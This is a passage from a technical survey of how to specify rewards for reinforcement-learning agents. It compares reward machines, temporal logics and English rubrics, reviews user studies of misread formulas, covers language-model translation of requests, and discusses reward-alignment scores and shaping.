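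- **Risk-sensitive.** A designer prefers a certain delivery of 5 gems to an even chance of 0 or 10. If every gem earns the same reward, the two plans tie.
- **Multi-objective.** A designer cares about the smaller of two totals, such as bridges and gem deliveries. With a sum, more of one can make up for less of the other.
- **Modal.** The agent must always be able to get back to the shed, whether or not it ever goes there.

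A reward machine can handle some of this. In the risk example, it could count gems and give a reward of 1 for each of the first five and 0.5 for each one after that. Ignoring discounting, the certain plan then earns 5 and the gamble earns 3.75 on average. The modal example is harder because it depends on what the agent could do, which the history doesn't show. The machine would need a proposition such as *can_return*, and the labelling function would have to solve a planning problem at every step.

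Subramani and colleagues also describe the objective of making an outcome happen with a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for anything higher. No scoring of runs can express this, because any score that rewards the outcome makes 90% better than 60%. Neither reward machines nor LTL can therefore express it, since each gives a run a number and ranks policies by the average. Such objectives violate at least one of the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether that makes the objectives unreasonable.

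Their finding that reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other can't looks odd next to the translation of formulas into reward machines. A small example shows how both can be true. An agent starts in the shed and leaves with probability $p$ on each step. The LTL formula "eventually *outside*" scores a policy by the probability that the agent ever leaves. A reward machine can pay 1 when it first leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is

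$$\frac{p}{1 - 0.9\,(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of leaving on each step | Probability of ever leaving | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

LTL ranks the last three policies as equal and above the first. No reward machine can produce this ranking, because a small change in the policy can change the expected discounted return only slightly. If every policy with a positive $p$ had the same value, a policy with $p = 0$ would have that value too.

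A reward machine can express some rankings that an LTL formula cannot. Suppose three fixed routes lead to the factory, and the designer wants to rank them from best to worst. An LTL formula gives each route either 0 or 1, so at least two of them tie, whereas a reward machine can give them rewards of 3, 2 and 1.

The translation preserves the rewards on every history. But Camacho and colleagues did not prove that maximising the discounted rewards maximises the probability of satisfying a formula, and the table shows that these two objectives can rank policies differently. Their translation also covers only formulas that a finite history can settle or that treat each history as complete. This excludes "visit the shed again and again forever", which no finite history can satisfy or break.

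Subramani and colleagues compared only policies that depend on the current state, and some of their results may change for policies with memory. More broadly, several formalisms each do something the others can't. For example, ranking policies by average reward per step over an endless run can express some long-run conditions but ignores anything that happens only in the first million steps. The researchers therefore advise choosing a formalism for each task. A designer who follows that advice can't always use reward machines as the common target.

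One proposal joins the two formalisms. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) attach an infinite-run condition to an ordinary reward machine. The agent must first maximise the probability of satisfying the condition, and only then the discounted reward. ("Omega-regular" refers to sets of infinite sequences that finite machines can describe.)

In their example, a robot patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each round. A loose electrical wire blocks the corridor between two of them. The robot can avoid the wire by taking a longer way round, or it can try to repair the wire, with a one-in-five chance of being put out of action for good. Suppose every corridor takes equally long. A safe round then takes six corridors and a short one takes four. If the discount factor is close to 1, the comparison is roughly

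$$\frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17 \ \text{rewards per corridor for the safe plan}, \qquad \frac{0.8}{4} = 0.20 \ \text{for the risky one}.$$

A reward for each round therefore favours the repair as long as the chance of failure is below one in three. Hahn and colleagues add the condition that the robot completes rounds infinitely often. The safe plan satisfies this condition with certainty and the risky plan with probability 0.8, so the safe plan is preferred whatever the rewards are.

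The same construction can express a preference between acceptable plans, such as fetching the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot. But a strict priority can be too strong, as with the self-driving car that stays in its garage. Under such a priority, even a tiny increase in the probability of patrolling forever would outweigh any reward. Whether agents can reliably learn such conditions is a separate question.

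### One language or several

Anyone who reviews a mixed specification has to know every language in it. Whether a well-matched notation is worth that effort needs to be tested with people.

A less visible problem is that similar expressions in different languages can make different assumptions about time. In temporal logic, "eventually (*got_wood* and eventually *used_factory*)" allows any number of steps between the two events, while the regular expression "*got_wood* *used_factory*" describes a run of exactly two steps. The RML specifications of Donnelly and colleagues must also account for every step, so they include a pattern for steps on which the agent sees no letter. If a designer leaves out that pattern, the agent fails the task by crossing an empty square.

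Languages also differ in how they treat the end of a run. In LTL every step has a successor, so "not next *p*" and "next not *p*" mean the same. In LTLf they differ on the last step, where "next *p*" is false and "weak next *p*", which uses a second operator, is true whatever *p* is. This difference is easy to overlook, but it affects rewards because every history is evaluated as if it were complete. Take the rule "whenever it is night, be in the shed on the next step", and suppose steps 2 to 5 are dark and the agent is in the shed on steps 3 to 6.

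| Operator | Steps that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| ordinary next | 1, 6 |
| weak next | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

If a designer copies the rule from LTL into LTLf and keeps the ordinary "next", the agent goes without the reward all night, even though it did nothing wrong.

Sometimes the assumption about time is missing from the formula. In the 2018 paper by Camacho and colleagues, a robot must make sure a patient takes medication every day after lunch. The formula states that the patient takes the medication at some point, and not before lunch. It contains nothing about days, so it expresses the instruction only if each run lasts one day. If this formula were combined with a regular expression for a week of deliveries, it would require only one dose a week.

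Designers can avoid most of these mismatches if, before writing any clauses, they agree on one list of propositions, one rule for labelling steps, and one definition of when a run ends. RML helps somewhat with the last definition, because its monitor distinguishes a specification that is permanently satisfied or violated from one that is only satisfied or violated so far.

A designer could instead use a single, richer language. LDLf is as expressive as finite automata, and a designer who needs to count could write everything in RML. Donnelly and colleagues support this with a task in which the agent visits A some number of times, then B, then C if it visited A fewer than $M$ times and D otherwise. The RML specification stays the same length as $M$ grows, while a reward machine needs a separate state for each count below $M$.

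They claim that counting automata grow in the same way because these automata can only test whether a counter is zero, but that seems too pessimistic. Under the definition of Bester and colleagues, a machine can add $M - 1$ to a counter on the first visit to A and subtract 1 on each later visit until the counter reaches zero. One counter is enough because, at B, it is zero exactly when the agent has visited A at least $M$ times.

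A short specification in a powerful language can still be wrong. For $M = 3$, the paper's RML formula requires C after three or more visits to A and D after fewer, but the text describes the reverse.

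## Whether people can read and write these specifications

Donnelly and colleagues know RML well, yet their formula requires the opposite of what their English describes. Researchers who favour formal languages often claim that people can read them easily. Siu, Leahy and Mann looked for evidence of this in research from 2012 to 2022 for *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

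Reading a specification can mean judging whether a given run satisfies it, or predicting everything an agent that satisfies it might do. Designers also have to turn English requests into specifications. Researchers have tested all three abilities, and people are much better at some than at others.

### Judging runs and writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whether runs satisfied LTL formulas, describe formulas in English, and write formulas for English sentences. Ninety students first invented questions and answered each other's. The team then gave the questions that exposed the most confusion to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. One asked for a formula meaning that the red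 light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first.

In the follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested five more groups, three of them on both LTL and LTLf. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the groups from the earlier study at the top.

| Group | Judging a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
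|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course using LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, textbook only | 27% | 48% | 66% |
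| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

(In the top three rows, the figures for judging runs count only the errors that the researchers could classify.)

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But writing was the hardest task for every group, and a reward designer has to do it. The symposium participants, who were leading experts, got a third of their formulas wrong, though many had only 15 minutes for the test.

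These were short, abstract exercises, and in practice people could use software to check a formula against a system. Greenman and colleagues point out that this check doesn't help if the system and the formula contain the same mistake. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the agent learns its behaviour from the specification, so an agent trained successfully on a wrong formula will satisfy it.

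### Recurrent misreadings

Many of the errors follow a pattern. Both studies classified them, and the table gives an example of each main kind.

| Mistake | Example | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | writing "always (if *red*, then *green*)" for "once red comes on, green stays on" | green has to be on only while red is |
| Leaving out "eventually" | writing "*blue*" for "blue comes on at some point" | blue is on at the first step |
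| Letting "until" wait forever | reading "*red* until *green*" as true if green never comes on | green must come on |
| Making "until" exclusive | reading "*red* until *green*" as "red goes off when green comes on" | red may stay on |
| Choosing the wrong step | writing "*red* and *green*" for "red and then green" | both are on at the same step |
| Spreading "next" | reading "next next next *blue*" as "blue for three steps" | blue is on three steps from now |
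| Forgetting the beginning | writing "eventually (*red* and next always not *red*)" for "red is on exactly once" | red may have been on earlier too |
| Splitting the run at "until" | writing "(always *green*) until (always not *green*)" for "green is on, then off for good" | green is never on |
| Restarting "always" | writing "always (*blue* and next not *blue*)" for "blue alternates" | nothing can satisfy it |
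| Assuming a next step (LTLf) | reading "not next *blue*" as "there is a second step without blue" | also true if the run has only one step |
| Looking for a last step (LTL) | writing "eventually always *green*" for "green is on in the final state" | an infinite run has no final state |

Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. The two misreadings of "until" appeared mainly when people read them. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud wrongly took "until" to be satisfied even if its second condition never came true. A designer who makes this mistake might write "*at_shed* until *daylight*" for E2, expecting an agent to satisfy it by staying inside even if the run ends before dawn.

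The "exactly once" mistake is hard to spot because the formula sounds right. Greenman and colleagues found it in 24 answers from 14 people, and the earlier study had found the same mistake in a published robotics paper. On finite histories it can remove the limit altogether. Suppose the designer uses "weak next", which is true when there is no next step. Any history in which red has been on at all contains a last red step, and red is never on after it. The formula is therefore true however often red has been on. A correct version also covers the steps before:

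$$(\neg\,\textit{red})\ \text{until}\ \big(\textit{red} \wedge \text{weak next always}\,(\neg\,\textit{red})\big).$$

Another of their questions shows how the meaning can change between logics:

$$\text{always}\,\big(\textit{red} \rightarrow \text{next}\,(\neg\,\textit{red} \wedge \text{next}\ \textit{red})\big).$$

In LTL, this formula means that once the red light has come on, it blinks forever. In LTLf, every red step still requires another red step two steps later, but a finite run eventually ends, so the formula is true only if red is never on. Seven people missed this, including one who answered that the run must have at least three steps. A designer who used the formula in a reward specification to make a light blink would reward the agent for keeping it off.

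### Foreseeing what an agent might do

Someone approving a specification has to consider every run that satisfies it. Siu and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic, as in "always between seconds 10 and 20, the speed is below 3". Sixty-two people, 13 of whom called themselves familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 specifications. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

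Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "this always wins" every time could expect to score 50%, slightly more than their average.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about those that guaranteed a win and wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the bridge formula for E1, because an agent that builds the bridge is easier to imagine than one that wastes its wood.

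Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Vinter and others, in which computer scientists trained in the formal language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when formulas mentioned real things. Meaningful names such as *got_wood* therefore have a drawback. The name helps a colleague check the labelling function, but it may also lead them to assume that the wood is still in the bag.

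*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), the successor study, tried to improve people's judgement through active learning, in which learners work on problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study. The training doesn't explain the higher score, because the three groups (no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback) did not differ significantly. Both studies come from the same MIT laboratory, so it would be useful to see whether others get similar results.

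No published study appears to have asked people to read a reward machine or reward code and work out what rewards it gives. Booth and colleagues tested people who wrote rewards as four numbers, and over half of those rewards failed to encode the task. A similar test with reward machines would be easy to run, for example by showing people the machine for the coffee task and asking which steps of a run produce a reward.

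### What might help

One remedy is to fill in the blanks of a ready-made formula, called a specification pattern, instead of writing a formula from scratch. Greenman and colleagues report that Dwyer and colleagues developed a taxonomy of patterns from industrial and academic examples, and that Menghi and colleagues drew patterns for robot missions from hundreds of natural-language specifications. One of the robot patterns requires the robot to visit places in a strict order. Greenman and colleagues think a shorthand for this pattern would prevent the "exactly once" mistake.

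These catalogues collect the properties people commonly want to specify, not the mistakes they make when specifying them. A catalogue can supply a correct formula for each reading of "stay in the shed", but the designer still has to know which one fits. A formula that is right for checking a system may also be a poor reward, like the LTLf coffee formula that rewards the robot when nobody has asked for anything.

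Structured English replaces the symbols with words. Siu and colleagues showed each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. At least part of the difficulty must therefore lie in working out a specification's consequences rather than in remembering what the symbols mean.

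English keywords can cause errors. One group in the first Greenman study used a language that wrote the "next" operator as *after*. The operator applies to one statement, so "after *red*" means that red is on at the next step. In English, "after" connects two things, and some students wrote "*red* after (not *red*)". The software treated a space between two statements as "and", so it accepted this formula and read it as saying that red is on now and off at the next step. In a later round, the researchers renamed the operator *next_state*, which seemed to help, and the language's maintainers agreed to change the rule about spaces.

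The decision trees are also the nearest thing to evidence about diagrams. Some participants found them the easiest format and others the hardest. But a decision tree sorts cases and doesn't show how the situation changes from step to step, as a reward machine does. The result gives little reason to expect people to succeed or fail with diagrams of reward machines.

Example runs look more promising, because judging a run was the easiest task in both Greenman studies. A program can find useful examples by running the automata for two candidate formulas side by side and searching for the shortest run that one accepts and the other rejects. For the two versions of "red is on exactly once", that run has two steps, with red on at both. The designer can see that red is on twice without understanding either formula.

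*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool of this general kind, called STL Debugger. A user writes a formula, looks at examples generated from it, notices where they differ from what was intended, and revises the formula. The researchers used it to formalise dangerous driving scenarios and, in their own experience rather than in a controlled test, found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

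The examples should include runs that a reader wouldn't think of. If a tool shows only sensible-looking runs that satisfy the formula, it will reinforce the habit of approving. The follow-up by Greenman and colleagues recommends runs whose early steps satisfy only part of what follows "eventually", which would expose the "exactly once" mistake. Its findings also went into an online course, the LTL Tutor. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a presentation about turning such misconceptions into teaching material, compares two readings of "*x* until *y*", one of which requires *x* to become false when *y* becomes true. A run in which both are true on the same step distinguishes the two readings.

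Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. A reader who tends to approve things then can't simply say yes.

### From an English request to a machine

Because people find writing formulas harder than reading them, it makes sense to let a language model do the writing. *RM-VLM* does this in three steps:

1. The model receives the English descriptions of all the tasks in an environment, along with a description of the environment and its physical rules. It lists the propositions that the tasks need.
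2. For each task, it divides the request into independent subtasks and writes a small reward machine for each.
3. The small machines are combined into one.

In one of the paper's requests, the agent must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid triangles. The model could divide this into one machine for the order and another for avoiding triangles.

The researchers tested this on 12 requests, ten times each, using Gemma-4-31B, a language model that also reads images. The propositions the model listed always covered what the tasks required. In 114 of 120 attempts, its machine was equivalent to the experts' machine, meaning the two behaved identically on every sequence of labels. The other six were malformed. When the model received the experts' propositions instead of its own, all 120 machines were equivalent.

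The kind of failure matters as much as the number. A program can detect a malformed machine and ask for another, but a well-formed machine with the wrong meaning might go unnoticed. The test found no machines of the second kind, but it made repeated attempts at only 12 different requests. If those requests were a random sample, finding no such misreading would still be compatible with a rate of about 22%, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. The requests were also fairly clear, with phrases like "in that order" and "but never pick up a box". For a request with more than one reading, like E2, a match with an expert's machine would show only that the model and the expert had chosen the same one.

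Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write reward code instead of a machine. Their agents work on two levels. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching an egg, and a low-level policy carries it out. The model writes a reward for each level:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_L(s, o, a).$$

Here $o$ is the current subtask, $o^-$ the previous one, $s$ the state and $a$ the action. A reward that depends on $o^-$ can encourage fetching a different kind of object from last time, and one that depends on $o$ can penalise going near a stool only on the way to fetch or deliver an egg. A reward on states and actions alone can express neither unless the state contains the missing information. However, $o^-$ records only one previous subtask, whereas a reward machine can track a whole sequence.

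The researchers generated 24 candidate rewards of each kind for each task, removed those whose code didn't work, and trained agents with the rest. The table shows how many of the agents that completed the task also achieved the best possible score for following the instructions.

| Simulated task | Instructions | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | deliver all supplies of one type before switching; avoid hazards while carrying them | 12.5% | 69% |
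| Household | alternate between apples and eggs; avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | chop vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

In the rescue and household tasks, the ordinary reward could not express the instruction about order, so its failure there was expected. The language model invented variables that the environment didn't provide, or guessed from the agent's position which object it had last delivered. When the target language can't express a request, a model may also produce working code for a different one. Asked to keep the agent away from the stool "on its way" to an egg, the language model wrote a penalty that applied only when the agent picked something up or put it down.

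The kitchen result is a fairer comparison because an ordinary reward can express the chopping order there, but only one candidate got it right. The model would have had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, while the two-level version could refer to the subtask "chop onion". Part of the advantage in the other two tasks may come from the prompts. The ordinary method received a single description, while the two-level method received separate instructions for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out, so somebody had already done part of the translation for it.

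Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people to watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well they followed the English instructions. Agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.76 for sticking to one type of supply and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 2.42 and 1.70 for the other agents. The participants never saw the code, so their ratings support the translation from English into rewards but don't show that anyone could have checked it by reading the code.

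People's ratings did not always match the formal score. In the kitchen, 13 of the 14 agents with two-level rewards followed the chopping order perfectly according to a handwritten reward, but only ten received a perfect rating from every participant. At least three agents therefore satisfied the researchers' version of the instruction but not every participant's. Some participants may have been strict or inattentive, but people can also understand the same instruction differently.

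### When the English text is the reward

Developers of language models often leave out the formal version. They write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and a second model, the grader, decides how well an answer meets each one. With weights $w_i$, criteria $c_i$ and the grader's scores $g$, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, g(c_i, y).$$

A rubric looks like the list of pairs that Bacchus and colleagues introduced, with English sentences in place of the formulas. Anyone can read it, and adding a requirement takes one more line. But a formula has the same meaning in every program that implements the logic correctly, while a rubric's criterion affects the reward only once a particular grader interprets it.

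Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 5 points for "advises the patient to see a doctor" and 2 points for "uses plain language". An answer in plain language suggests mentioning the symptom at the next check-up. One grader counts this as advice to see a doctor and gives 7 points, while another requires more urgency and gives 2. If a developer replaces one grader with the other during training, the reward for this answer changes even though the rubric stays the same.

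One comparison method in *RM-VLM* works much like a rubric with a single criterion. A vision-language model reads the whole request and judges whether the agent has completed it. Agents trained on these judgements opened both the drawer and the window in 73% of runs. They visited a red, a green and a blue triangle in the right order in only 14% of runs, while agents with a reward machine did so every time.

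Another test in the same paper helps explain the difference. A vision-language model estimated an agent's progress from shuffled images, and the researchers measured how well its estimates correlated with the images' true order. For "reach a red object or a triangle", the correlation was 0.93, and asking about the two goals separately raised it only to 0.94. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", it was 0.54, but it rose to 0.99 when the researchers split the run at the point where the agent reached the triangle. The model evidently had no trouble with "or" but couldn't tell from a single image what had happened before. Somebody grading a written answer with a rubric has the whole text, so this weakness should matter less there.

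Everyone can read the English specification "stay in the shed at night", but it has at least three meanings, and if only the English is kept, a grader has to choose among them. The formula "Always (*is_night* → *at_shed*)" has one meaning, but many readers will misunderstand it and tend to approve it anyway. If only the formula is kept, most people will find it hard to object to the specification.

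A designer can keep both the English and the formula, and use example runs to connect them. A language model translates the English into several candidate formulas, a program finds the shortest run on which they disagree, and a person decides what should happen in that run. For E2, the person would only have to decide whether the agent has already broken the rule if night has just fallen and it is still outside gathering wood. People or programs do each of these steps fairly well, but there is still little evidence for the combination.

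## Checking that training follows the specification

A trained agent can break a specification even when people agree on what the specification means. The numbers attached to the formulas may give the wrong runs higher scores, or training may fail to find the highest-scoring policy. A designer who only trains an agent and watches it can't tell these faults apart. Training also takes time, and Booth and colleagues showed that its outcome depends strongly on the algorithm and its settings. It therefore makes sense to test the specification by itself before training an agent.

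### Tests on hand-made histories

A reward specification takes a history and returns numbers, so a designer can test it like any other program. The designer writes short histories, including bad and borderline ones, and notes which steps should earn the reward before running the specification. The table shows this test for the E1 formula from Camacho and colleagues, with a reward of 1 attached.

| Events on steps 1–4 | Steps that should earn the reward | Steps that do |
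|---|---|---|
| gets wood, gets iron, uses factory, waits | 3 | 3, 4 |
| uses factory, gets wood, gets iron, waits | none | none |
| gets wood, gets iron, spends the wood elsewhere, uses factory | none | 4 |
| gets iron, uses factory, waits, waits (had wood from the start) | 2 | none |

Four short histories expose the repeated reward, the wasted wood and the wood that the agent already had. The bottom row is borderline because someone who reads "collecting wood" strictly would expect no reward there. Filling in the middle column first guards against approving whatever the program returns.

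A search can find mistakes that nobody thought to include in the hand-made histories. A program explores pairs of environment state and machine state, shortest runs first, until it finds a run that earns the reward. For E2, it finds a one-step run in daylight, which shows that the agent can earn the reward without seeing the shed. For E1, a search over labels alone finds a one-step run in which the agent gets wood, gets iron and uses the factory all at once. The game may not allow that, so the search needs the game's rules or a list of impossible labels. The designer can also search for the shortest run that earns the reward while *made_bridge* stays false, which will find the run in which the agent wastes wood.

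### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

To find out whether the weights are right, the designer has to compare runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, a program ranks the same runs by their return, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

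$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The paper's example gives a self-driving car four options: arrive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0), crash (−50), or take a gamble that ends in a safe arrival nine times in ten and in a crash otherwise. The gamble has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on the other five pairs of options, so the score is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The score changes with the size of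 the crash penalty.

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.55 |
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −100 | −1 | 1.00 |

(In the top row, crashing ties with staying parked, so $X = 1$ and the score is $3/\sqrt{30}$.)

The score reaches 1 once the penalty for a crash exceeds 90. Without the gamble, it would reach 1 at a penalty of 50, because the reward then ranks the three certain outcomes correctly. If chance matters in the task, the ranking should include gambles. A gamble with a tiny risk also sets an upper limit on the penalty. If the person would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to arrive, the penalty must be less than about 10 million.

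Muslimani and colleagues define the score for Markovian rewards, but it needs only the return of each run, so it works for reward machines too. The score depends on which runs people rank. The researchers recommend varied runs and took theirs from agents partly trained with different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the game with food and water, scores based on 12 runs correlated closely with scores based on 1,200. But the score can't reveal a loophole that none of the ranked runs exploits, so any strange runs that the search finds should be added to the ranked set.

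In the user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The "expert" ranking that participants used came from a program that counted the steps on which the agent was fed, and the researchers judged the trained agents by the same count. A participant could therefore do well just by choosing the reward with the higher score.

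*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 other practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return of each run, but only six also saw the score. Agents trained with those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the difference only just passed a one-sided test. The score saved little work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

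The same paper uses a smooth version of the score to learn a reward from people's comparisons. For each pair it computes

$$\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_{\text{preferred}} - G_{\text{other}})\big),$$

which is close to 1 if the reward clearly ranks the pair correctly and close to −1 if it clearly gets the pair wrong. Training maximises the average. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, while agents trained with the game's own reward always did. With a simulated one-legged robot, learned rewards led to an average return of about 1,011, measured by the environment's own reward, and training on that reward directly led to 2,540. So a reward fitted to people's comparisons can still produce a mediocre agent.

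### When a higher return means less compliance

A reward can rank all runs correctly when their outcomes are certain and still favour a policy that fails more often. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee. A fast route takes 5 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while a slow one takes 10 steps and always succeeds.

| Discount factor | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.8 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.52$ | $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ |
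| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent prefers the fast route as long as that route succeeds more than 59% of the time. A graph of the return would show progress when the agent switches from the slow route to the fast one, even though its failure rate rises from 0 to 20%. Designers should therefore record how many runs satisfy each formula, separately from the return.

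The slow route has the higher expected discounted return when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.956 ($\gamma^5 > 0.8$). If the fast route succeeded 99% of the time, the threshold would be about 0.998. A designer who doesn't know the success rates can't calculate the threshold in advance.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call a translation from formulas to rewards optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The translation has to work for all transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. They proved that some LTL formulas have no such translation into a discounted reward machine. The coffee routes illustrate the difficulty, because whatever discount factor below 1 the designer chooses, the sure route may be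 so long that it earns a lower return than a less certain one.

Training usually finds a policy that is only close to the best. Alur and colleagues also considered translations that may change the environment, for example by adding memory. Even these can't guarantee that a policy with nearly the highest discounted return is also nearly the most likely to satisfy the formula, whether the formula bans something or sets a goal to reach.

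### Objectives without an end

An agent may also need an unlimited amount of experience. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that, with high probability, they propose a clearly inferior policy only a limited number of times. The designer can calculate that limit from the number of states and actions, the size of the specification and the desired accuracy, without knowing the transition probabilities.

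Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for all bans over infinite runs. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved the stronger result that no algorithm can offer it for any LTL formula that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps, even if the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

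E3 shows why. Suppose an agent can wait in either of two corners. Zombies never come to the first, and they come to the second with probability one in a million per step. Over an infinite run, an agent in the second corner is certain to meet a zombie. But after 10,000 steps of practice there, it has only about a 1% chance of having seen one, so the corners look the same. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because the risk could always be smaller.

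If runs last 200 steps, the corners differ by only 0.02 percentage points, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Yang and colleagues also showed that formulas decided within a fixed number of steps can be learned with the PAC guarantee. With a fixed run length, the designer can also set the discount factor to 1, which makes the expected value of a one-time reward of 1 equal to the probability of success. But the agent then gains nothing by finishing sooner, and it must be given the number of steps left.

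A designer may also know a minimum probability for any event that can happen. If that minimum is one in a thousand per step, then 3,000 steps without a zombie are fairly strong evidence that a corner is safe, because a dangerous corner would go that long without one at most about 5% of the time.

Another reply is to change the logic. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* suggests extending its method to discounted versions of LTL, in which meeting a requirement is worth less the later the agent meets it. With a factor of 0.9 per step, "eventually deliver coffee" would be worth 0.52 on the fast route and 0.39 on the slow one, so an agent that takes the fast route would be following the specification correctly. But the specification would now include a preference for speed over reliability, and the designer has to decide whether it belongs there.

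Average rewards avoid this preference. If a reward machine gives 1 on every step after the delivery, the average reward per step over an endless run is 0.8 for the fast route and 1 for the slow one. For E3, the machine can give 1 on every step until the first violation. Objectives such as "visit the shed again and again" are harder. If the machine gives 1 for each visit, a policy with a 0.8 chance of visiting every second step forever and a 0.2 chance of never visiting averages 0.4. A policy that always visits every hundredth step averages only 0.01, although it satisfies the formula more reliably. Average rewards also don't remove the need for unlimited experience, since the two corners still look the same during practice. Alur and colleagues add that learning algorithms for average rewards converge only under certain assumptions about the environment.

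### Shaping the coffee machine

When the agent almost never earns a reward, potential-based shaping, the method behind HPRS, can speed up learning. For a reward machine, the designer gives each machine state $u$ a number $\Phi(u)$, its potential, and the agent receives

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

when the machine moves from $u$ to $u'$. Camacho and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small game in which the player chooses the labels, work out the highest possible return from each state, and put a minus sign in front. For the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 once it has coffee, and 0 after a delivery or a failure.

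| Machine state | What happens | Original reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet | nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| no coffee yet | reaches the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no coffee yet | steps on a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| has coffee | nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| has coffee | steps on a decoration | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has coffee | reaches the office | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As in HPRS, the changes in potential cancel out, and over an endless run they add 0.9 to the return of every policy. Anyone who read the totals as a specification would wrongly conclude that the designer wants the agent to trample the decorations and doesn't care about fetching coffee.

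| Run | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| steps on a decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |
| wanders about forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| coffee on step 2, office on step 4 | 0.73 | 1.63 |

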